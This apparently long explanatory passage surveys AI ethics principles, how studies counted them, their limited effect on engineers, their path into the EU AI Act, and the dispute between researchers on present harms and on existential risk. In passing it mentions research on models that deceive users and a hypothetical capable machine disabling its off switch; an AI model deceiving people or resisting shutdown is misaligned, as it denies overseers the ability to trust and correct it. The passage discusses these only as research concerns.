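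Counts of how often each principle appears are good evidence of which ideas organisations felt they had to mention, and when. In the documents Corrêa's team found, transparency was not among the ten most common principles in 2014 but was the most common by 2018. The team suspected that organisations like to show concern about problems engineers already have some idea how to solve.

The exact percentages mean less, because a smaller sample of better-known documents, or a broader definition, can make the agreement look stronger. Jobin and her co-authors found privacy in 56 per cent of their documents, while Corrêa's team collected 137 descriptions of it from 200 documents, which suggests about 69 per cent. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, who chose 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight broad themes, found privacy in 97 per cent of them and fairness in all of them.

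Jobin's 84 documents are not independent of one another. They include all six lists that the AI4People committee merged, the merged list itself, two versions of "Ethically Aligned Design" and three yearly reports by AI Now. Agreement among 20 organisations would be more impressive if each had reached the same principle on its own than if 19 had copied it from one, but the count would be the same in both cases.

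A document may mention long-run risk without endorsing the concern. The 2016 White House report, for example, raised superintelligence mainly to set it aside. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that existential threats were among the least discussed topics, and that most of the documents that did discuss them called the concern uncertain or unrealistic. Corrêa's team classed about half of its documents as concerned with both short-term and long-term problems, but it counted lost jobs and environmental damage as long-term problems, so the figure does not measure concern about extinction. Only about 2 per cent of the documents dealt mainly with the long term.

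### One word, four demands

Transparency is the most popular principle, but the word can mean different things in different documents. The four documents below all include some form of it, so they would appear to agree in a simple count. Their differences are clearer in a specific case, such as when a bank's software turns down a customer for a loan.

| Document | What the bank would have to do |
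|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles | Be able to find out why, if the system has caused harm |
| ARCC framework, from the Chinese company Tencent | Tell the customer about the system's purpose, function and limits; explain decisions "when appropriate"; promote audits of the algorithm |
| Practical guide by the consultancy PwC | Let people look at the model, its data and its reasoning, with explanations suited to each audience |
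| Montreal Declaration | Tell the customer that software was involved; justify the decision in language she understands; open the code to the relevant authorities |

A bank could satisfy the Asilomar principle with an internal record that the customer never sees. Corrêa and colleagues compared the Tencent and PwC texts and noticed that only Tencent's mentions audits and a right to know, and only PwC's mentions adapting the explanation to the audience. A customer who wanted to challenge the bank's decision would do best under the Montreal Declaration, because she would learn that a program had taken part and which factors had counted most.

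These differences partly depend on who wrote the principles. In Jobin's sample, the groups that wanted audits were mainly data protection offices and non-profits, while companies more often suggested technical solutions. An audit lets an outsider find fault with the company, whereas the company can build and control a technical tool itself.

The meaning of "fairness" varies in the same way. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, connected it with AI creating social and economic opportunities for everyone. A group in New Zealand defined it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. A bank that judged every application correctly but never offered loans in poor districts might be fair in the New Zealand group's sense but not in the Internet Society's.

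### Who wrote the documents

Schiff and colleagues set out to find such differences in 112 documents from January 2016 to July 2019. They scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a real discussion. Two people scored every document separately, then settled their disagreements in more than 40 hours of meetings.

| | Governments and international bodies | Companies | Non-governmental organisations |
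|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 26 | 32 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Average score per topic | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |

Companies covered fewer topics and were less likely to discuss law in detail. More than half of the government documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with about a third of those from non-governmental organisations and a fifth of those from companies. About three-quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while half of the government documents involved many people or organisations.

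Company documents were about a third as long as the others, so their lower scores do not necessarily mean that companies cared less. When Schiff's team left out the topics that a document did not cover at all, the average scores were nearly equal. The lower scores therefore came more from covering fewer topics than from treating them in less depth. The team also judged participation only from what each document stated, so a company that had consulted widely without mentioning it would count as closed.

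Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, and non-governmental organisations more about accountability and misinformation. Companies gave relatively high priority to problems such as bias, which they can present as something for engineers to fix by changing the software. But a company that discusses unemployment may have to ask whether it should sell the software at all.

All these studies are biased towards English and rich countries. Schiff's team read only documents in English or with a good translation. Jobin and her co-authors could read five European languages, but all their search phrases were in English. Of their 84 documents, 53 came from the United States, Britain or the European Union, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. "The global south is missing in the landscape", Jobin told Science|Business in *Who should write the rules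 for AI?* (2019).

This partly reflects who was writing such documents and partly where the researchers looked. Corrêa's team could also read Portuguese and Spanish, and its sample was more than twice as large, but South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5 per cent of it. China supplied 5.5 per cent and India a single document, although China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019. The team doubted that people in these countries were ignoring the ethics of AI. It noted, for example, that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for AI guidelines would miss. Without equally thorough searches in languages such as Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, nobody can be sure that the five most common principles in these samples are also the most common worldwide.

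## Whether principles changed what engineers, companies and lawmakers did

Counts of principles show what organisations were willing to publish, but not whether anyone behaved differently. There is little evidence that such texts change individual engineers' decisions, and a company can drop its principles when they become inconvenient, as Google did. The best-documented effect is on European law. Many of the lists included human oversight, and the EU AI Act has rules on it, but those rules will not bind anyone until December 2027.

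### An experiment on engineers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does.

The researchers needed realistic dilemmas, but the people they first interviewed were reluctant to discuss their own. So they adapted questions that programmers had posted on an online forum and added some cases from an earlier study of business students. They tested 21 short scenarios on nine graduate students and kept 11, preferring those that divided opinion because easy questions can be answered without a code of ethics. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that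 cheated on emissions tests.

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. All of them imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 90 of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

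Seeing the ACM's code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers of students or professionals in any of the 11 scenarios. In one scenario, a developer could copy work data onto a personal drive to continue at home or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that it was admirable of the ACM to keep its code up to date, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

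The result is weaker than it sounds. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. In the scenario about collecting users' data, 59 per cent of professionals with the code chose one of the options, compared with 46 per cent of those without it. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but the experiment would also usually miss a real effect that large. Participants also only said what they would do. An engineer with an angry manager and a deadline might forget the code, or might find it more useful than the participants did, as a reason to refuse.

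In a more encouraging side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software, whereas some of the others were. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, so this does not prove that a memorable case works better than a code of ethics. Researchers could test this by describing the scandal to a random half of the participants.

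Later research has looked at working conditions more than at codes. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues published interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into their companies' products. These workers struggled to get attention when a launch was near, could rarely express their goals in the metrics managers used to measure success, and lost their contacts whenever the company reorganised its teams. People who raised a problem often did so at some risk to their careers. The interviewees had an interest in their work being taken more seriously, but their accounts suggest that many engineers who agree with a principle still have little power to apply it.

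### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist who had worked with Cath on the comparison of government reports, explained this weakness by comparing AI development with medicine, the field from which AI4People had borrowed its principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argued that principles are useful in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

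The first is a common aim. Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, meaning that the law and professional codes oblige them to put patients' interests first. The companies that employ most AI developers owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt argued that although hospitals and drug companies also need money, they operate under strict rules that protect patients.

Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was mainly about professional conduct and doing patients good, and respect for patients' own choices came much later. Scandals forced some of the changes: Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about a 1974 law on research. AI developers come from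 many disciplines and have had no comparable reckoning, so they can all endorse "fairness" while meaning different things by it, and discover the disagreement only when they build something.

Third, medicine has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom consult the four principles at the bedside, because ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases have already turned them into more specific guidance. Developers had methods for bringing values into design, but researchers had tried them mainly at universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. IEEE 7000, published two years after Mittelstadt's paper, was an attempt to fill this gap.

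The last condition is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit and lose their licence. The ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but in most countries the expelled member can still work as a programmer. Mittelstadt cited a 2010 review of many studies in which merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

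This argument shows that AI lacked the conditions under which principles had worked in medicine, but not that principles are useless without those conditions. Still, the history of medicine supports Mittelstadt more strongly than the paper points out. The Nuremberg Code alone did not protect the men in the Tuskegee study, which continued for a quarter of a century after the code and ended in 1972 only after a journalist exposed it. Congress then made ethical review compulsory for much American research on people.

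Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and writing ethical rules for companies as well as for individual programmers. The second proposal addresses a gap, because a programmer who follows a code can make a product less biased but usually cannot decide whether the company should sell it.

### Ethics washing

Some critics suspected that companies did not want their principles to work. In a 2018 essay on ethics washing, the political scientist Ben Wagner argued that companies were using ethics to escape regulation, picking whichever commitments suited them.

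In April 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, publicly described the group's final guidelines as ethics washing, but also as the best text on the subject that anyone had produced so far. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the group's 52 members, many of whom came from industry. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and governments scoring their citizens. After other members objected, the final guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

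It is hard to prove such a motive. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What’s Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, listed six reasons for publishing an ethics document:

- to benefit society
- to gain a competitive advantage
- to plan changes inside the organisation
- to influence others, for example by heading off a law
- to appear responsible
- to appear to be a leader.

An organisation can have several of these motives at once. For example, Microsoft argued in a 2018 book that regulation would work best if everyone first had time to agree on key principles. A company could argue this because it wanted to delay regulation, because it sincerely believed it, or both. Schiff and colleagues suggested looking at what an organisation gives up by making a promise, since one that lets independent outsiders check its conduct is less likely to be merely signalling.

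Defenders answer that even an insincere promise can be useful once it is public. Google's staff could quote the company's principles to their managers, and when Google deleted its pledge on weapons in 2025, journalists could report the change only because the pledge had been public. American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies, including Facebook, that broke published privacy promises. This defence works best for definite promises. A regulator can prove that a company shared data it had promised to keep private, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had failed to be "socially beneficial".

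If companies hoped that principles would prevent regulation, the principles failed in Europe, where the Commission proposed an AI law in 2021. The United States Congress has still not passed a comparable law, but it might not have passed one even if there had been no principles.

### From the lists to European law

In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a unified law with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. Two sets of principles published that spring helped lead to the EU AI Act.

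The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its Principles on AI in May 2019. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, reported that the Trump administration endorsed them, as did six countries outside the organisation, including Brazil and Argentina. In June the G20 countries, including China and Russia, which are not OECD members, agreed on principles derived from the OECD's. Neither text is binding, but the AI Act, which is binding law, has a definition of an "AI system" that closely follows the one the OECD adopted in 2023.

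The Commission's expert group, which included Metzinger, published a draft in December 2018 and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). A trial of the guidelines began that June. The group derived seven requirements, the first of which was human agency and oversight, from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In the preamble to the AI Act, Recital 27 lists all seven requirements, and Recital 7 states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

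Human oversight became more exact as it passed from text to text:

| Text | What it asks for | Who has to act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles (2017) | People choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI | Not stated | None |
| OECD Principles (2019) | Safeguards that suit the context, such as a "capacity for human determination" | Anyone who develops or operates AI | None |
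| Expert group's guidelines (2019) | A person can step into each decision, monitor the system, or decide whether to use it at all | Developers and organisations that use AI | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | People can understand a high-risk system's limits, override its results and stop it | The provider designs for this; the organisation using it assigns trained staff | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

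The human oversight requirement became narrower when it became enforceable. The expert group's guidelines cover all AI, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Other requirements were weakened more. For example, the Act leaves the environmental effects of high-risk systems mostly to voluntary codes.

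The most precise rule, more specific than anything in the lists, concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the law lets the EU or a member state waive this rule if it considers the check disproportionate in policing, border control, migration or asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

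For most systems the Act requires only that people can oversee them "effectively". Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and its software rejects 900. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds on each rejected application would need five hours, so she might confirm them all, especially if the software is usually right. Psychologists call this over-reliance on a machine "automation bias", and Article 14 requires the provider to help her stay aware of it. An inspector could add 50 good applications to the rejected pile and count how many she reinstated. If she reinstated 30, the inspector would still not know whether 60 per cent was enough, because the Act sets no pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is hard to define effective oversight and to develop a test for it.

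### Influence or coincidence

Human oversight appears in both the lists and the Act, but this does not prove that the lists influenced the Act. A 1995 EU directive already restricted fully automated decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted before the Asilomar conference, gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. European officials could have extended these rules to other systems without drawing on the lists.

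However, the Commission itself described a direct link to the guidelines. In a White Paper of February 2020, it reported that feedback from organisations testing them had shown that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight, transparency and traceability. When it proposed the Act in 2021, it said that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the guidelines. Officials may exaggerate how much they listened to experts, but the sequence of trial, reported gap and legal requirement is good evidence that the guidelines influenced the Act.

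The evidence that the earlier lists had an effect is weaker. Schiff and colleagues found that official documents from the European Commission, Britain, Australia and elsewhere mentioned the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal and Toronto declarations or "Ethically Aligned Design". Malta's government wrote that the Asilomar Principles would guide its AI strategy. But governments also cite well-known documents to show that they belong among the leaders, so the documents they cite may have had little influence on their decisions.

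Unusual wording is better evidence of influence, because two committees could easily both think of human control but are much less likely to choose the word "explicability" independently. AI4People used it only weeks before the expert group's first draft did, and Luciano Floridi, who chaired AI4People, also belonged to the expert group. AI4People had merged six earlier lists of principles, so some of their content probably reached the Commission this way.

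Researchers could learn more about the effect on lawmakers by comparing successive drafts of a law with the submissions and minutes from the time of each change. For companies, they could compare those that adopted a principle with similar ones that did not, much as the repeat of "Gender Shades" compared the companies named in the first audit with Amazon. For engineers, the best test would be to give a code or checklist to randomly chosen teams working on real products, then have outsiders inspect the products without knowing which teams had used it.

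### The AI Act in December 2026

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its first bans, which took effect in February 2025, cover practices including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to them being treated badly without justification or in unrelated settings. One of Metzinger's red lines became law six years after the expert group had softened it. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons, another of his red lines, because it excludes military AI.

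The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's researchers note that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

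The new date may also matter less than it seems, because a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program before December 2027 can keep selling the same program without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The amendments also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

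Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued from the opposite side that the changes were mostly cosmetic. She thought the Act still demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only given itself more time. She may be right about companies' long-term obligations, but the 16-month delay matters to people whom hiring software wrongly rejects in the meantime.

The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT (2026). For example, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Since 2 December, the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems intended to make such images and those that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards.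 Lawmakers added the ban because "nudification" apps had spread, which shows that events can shape the law as much as principles do.

Parliament and the member states added the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to the Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations. Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It alone supervises these models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

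Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply but, unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write a harmonised standard for these models.

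## Present harms and existential risk: how the two groups compared

The EU AI Act covers both biased hiring software and very capable general-purpose models. In the mid-2010s, two mostly separate groups of researchers studied these subjects and argued about which deserved more attention. The table describes typical members of each group, though some people belonged to both.

| | Researchers on present harms | Researchers on existential risk |
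|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions by systems in use | Loss of control over machines more capable than people, or catastrophic misuse |
| Who is responsible | Companies and agencies that sell or use the systems | Developers who give a machine the wrong goal or neglect safety to win a race |
| Evidence | Audits, public records, interviews | Philosophical arguments, forecasts, experiments on small systems |
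| Remedies | Disclosure, impact assessments, legal limits, bans | Technical research, cooperation between developers, later a halt |
| Main funders | Universities, foundations, some technology companies | Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy |
| Where they published | Fairness conferences, law reviews, yearly reports | Machine-learning conferences, books, their own websites |

Whether anyone could be held responsible affected many of the other differences between the two groups. A campaigner against a biased risk score could name the county that used it, the company that sold it and the defendants it harmed, and could ask a court or a council to intervene. Nobody had built the machine that Nick Bostrom feared, so people worried about it had no one to sue and had to persuade those who might build it. This is partly why they were on friendlier terms with the big laboratories than the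 other group was.

The two groups also could not use the same evidence. ProPublica could count the people whom COMPAS had wrongly marked as higher risk, but comparable data on human extinction would come too late to help prevent it. The difference in evidence persisted into the 2020s. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. About 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated test scores, compared with 69 per cent of the ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1 per cent of the safety papers and about 10 per cent of the ethics papers.

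Little of today's safety research is directly about extinction, however. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways to control them. Most were about understanding how current models work, attacking them or training them to behave better. Some of this work may help with more capable systems later, and safety researchers publish a good deal outside conferences. Even so, 28 is a very low number for a field that critics accuse of thinking about little except catastrophe.

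### The charge of distraction

Crawford and Calo (2016) made the best-known case for putting present harms first, in a *Nature* article published the same week as the White House report on AI. Kate Crawford of AI Now and Ryan Calo of the first AI100 panel had both helped to organise the White House workshops. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to assess those systems' lasting effects on people.

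They considered the existing responses useful but not enough. Companies tended to fix problems after a scandal, as Google did when its software labelled a black couple as gorillas. Designers could ask future users about their values, but this usually assumed that someone would build the system. Thought experiments about superintelligence, or about a self-driving car choosing whom to kill, left out more ordinary questions, such as whether to spend the money on public transport instead.

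Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", the study of a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training data as needing further care. Someone who studied the hospital's rules as well as its data could have spotted the mistake.

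They showed convincingly that researchers had neglected present harms, but gave no evidence that less talk of superintelligence would have led to more research on those harms. In a newspaper article the same year, Crawford complained more bluntly that warnings by Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars". That was true, but the group concerned with present harms soon received money too. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund started in 2017 with $27 million, nearly three times Musk's 2015 gift, though Open Philanthropy also gave large sums to existential-risk institutes. Reliable totals for the two groups are hard to compile, because companies now pay for much of the work and some studies, such as those on whether chatbots deceive their users, could count as either kind.

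Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, considered one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts people from present harms. They doubted both steps, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not make anyone overlook present harms. They took more seriously the possibility that technology executives who warn of catastrophe while resisting regulation could draw attention away from what their products already do.

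### Stakes, time and shared problems

Defenders of work on existential risk reply first that much more is at stake. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI "doomsday", argues more carefully that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it.

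For someone who puts the chance that AI will kill all eight billion people at one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million lives, even without counting future generations, but for someone who puts it at one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives. The result therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Spending money on the problem also helps only if it makes the disaster less likely.

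Some critics also see self-interest in concern about extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports one argument that rich and powerful people fear extinction because it is almost the only harm from AI that would reach them. Such self-interest may explain why some donors find the subject attractive, but it does not make extinction less likely.

The second reply is that preparation takes time. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison would work only if people were sure to have enough warning. General-purpose systems arrived within a decade, so the people who started early look wiser now than they did then. But Ng could still answer that much of the early theory concerned machines quite unlike today's language models.

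The third reply is that the technical problems overlap. The pneumonia program would fit easily into *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It learned from patients who had received one kind of care, and its predictions would not have applied once its advice changed that care. An engineer might have discovered this by inspecting what the program had learned about asthma, or a sociologist by asking a nurse. But the overlap is only partial, because better engineering would not settle whether a court should use a risk score at all, and interviews with nurses would not show how to stop a highly capable machine from disabling its off switch.

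### The dispute over ideas

Timnit Gebru, who had co-written "Gender Shades", and the philosopher Émile Torres later attacked the existential-risk group's philosophy. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists give great weight to future generations.

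*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents her 2024 paper with Torres as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres traced the TESCREAL movements' ideas about intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that racist and other discriminatory attitudes were still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people used the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They urged researchers to build testable systems for well-defined tasks instead of attempting AGI.

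The history helps explain why certain people fund certain research. It does not show whether a very capable machine would be hard to control, because a person can reach a correct conclusion from objectionable premises. The label also covers many people who disagree, including both those racing to build AGI and those campaigning to stop them. Brennan asked in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative at all. The remedy Gebru and Torres propose is close to the prohibition on superintelligence sought by the Future of Life Institute, a main target of such criticism.

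### Attempts at reconciliation

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" and found their quarrel ironic because they often start from the same principle, that all lives count equally. Presentists apply it in opposing racial bias, and many futurists extend it to the far more numerous people not yet born.

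Baum instead divided people into those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about social effects, which would still be useful when today's distant problems became immediate. They could also support technical research that applies to both present and future AI, and help governments hire experts. These are sensible projects, and governments have since adopted the last one. But hardly anyone publicly defends building AI without regard to society, so the two groups give up little by uniting against that view, and Baum's proposal doesn't help a foundation divide its budget between their causes.

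Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Cambridge centres, argued in 2019 that each group needed the other's work. According to the abstract of *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, policies and collaborations set up for present problems could strongly affect the long run, and researchers working on present problems could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

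Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble, because "near-term" and "long-term" each mixed up four questions:

- Capability: is the research about present systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impact: is it about immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
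- Extremity: does it cover effects of every size or mainly the very large ones?

Research can fall anywhere between the extremes on each of these scales. Suppose, for example, that the police use facial recognition to identify people at demonstrations. The capability already exists, so most people would call this a near-term issue. One impact, the arrest of someone the software has misidentified, is immediate, and auditors can measure how often such errors occur. But people might also gradually stop protesting, and a government that could identify every opponent might become almost impossible to remove. That effect would come later and is much less certain, but it is also far more extreme. If such governments permanently took over the whole world, it would meet the definition of an existential risk.

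Both groups could therefore study the same software without giving up their priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone classed AI Now's research as mainly about the immediate effects of present systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI worked mostly on the long-run effects of both present and advanced systems, and the Leverhulme centre covered a much wider range. Prunkl and Whittlestone classed their own research as about the long-run effects of present or soon-expected systems, which they thought others had neglected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) later addressed part of this gap by proposing ways existing AI could worsen other existential risks.

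Prunkl and Whittlestone did not expect clearer labels to end the dispute. Two people could give the same answers to all four questions about facial recognition and still disagree about whether the worst-off people alive today should take priority over future generations.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024.

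The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these would be.

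In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and no such drop appeared in the larger third experiment.

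This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since each participant saw only five headlines. The study also did not measure what funders and officials do. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million cannot spend all of it on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

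Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that public concern rose when the messages described nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, whereas messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. These results may be more useful to campaigners than to funders. People who mainly fear extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

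### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper and then each author, and linked authors who had written together. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The two groups were therefore more separate than chance would predict, but not by a very large margin.

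They also warned that the two fields depended on a few go-betweens, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most research networks depend on a few very well-connected people, so little of this fragility is specific to safety and ethics. Of the authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. Many researchers evidently write about both, even if they seldom collaborate across them.

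Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how papers in each field treat the other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and had a language model score how far each discussed the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. It classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two and 32 were openly hostile. Ethics papers were more likely to be hostile, and safety papers were more likely to take one of the other two approaches.

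Disengagement is not necessarily a fault. A paper on making image classifiers more reliable has no particular reason to discuss longtermism, and most papers in any science ignore neighbouring fields. But both groups worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance, so researchers who do not read each other's work may solve the same problems twice.

Silva and Oduro's figures show that safety research did not grow by shrinking ethics research overall. Safety grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics at 6.0 per cent. The number of ethics papers also grew, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, although ethics lost some ground at the general machine-learning and language conferences. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, but paper counts cannot show whether it would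 have.

Silva and Oduro mainly criticized the safety papers for what they left out. Only eight mentioned race, and none named black communities. They acknowledged that this was partly due to a definition that assigned most work on bias to ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of field, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others had found that safety measures caused harm, such as filters for toxic language that treated speakers of African American English unfairly.

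### Across the line, then and now

Between 2015 and 2018, several initiatives worked on both present harms and existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute's first grants programme, the Leverhulme centre, AI100 and the Partnership on AI. IEEE covered both only in its drafts. The conference on AI, ethics and society, which began in 2018, also accepted papers on both subjects, including Prunkl and Whittlestone's.

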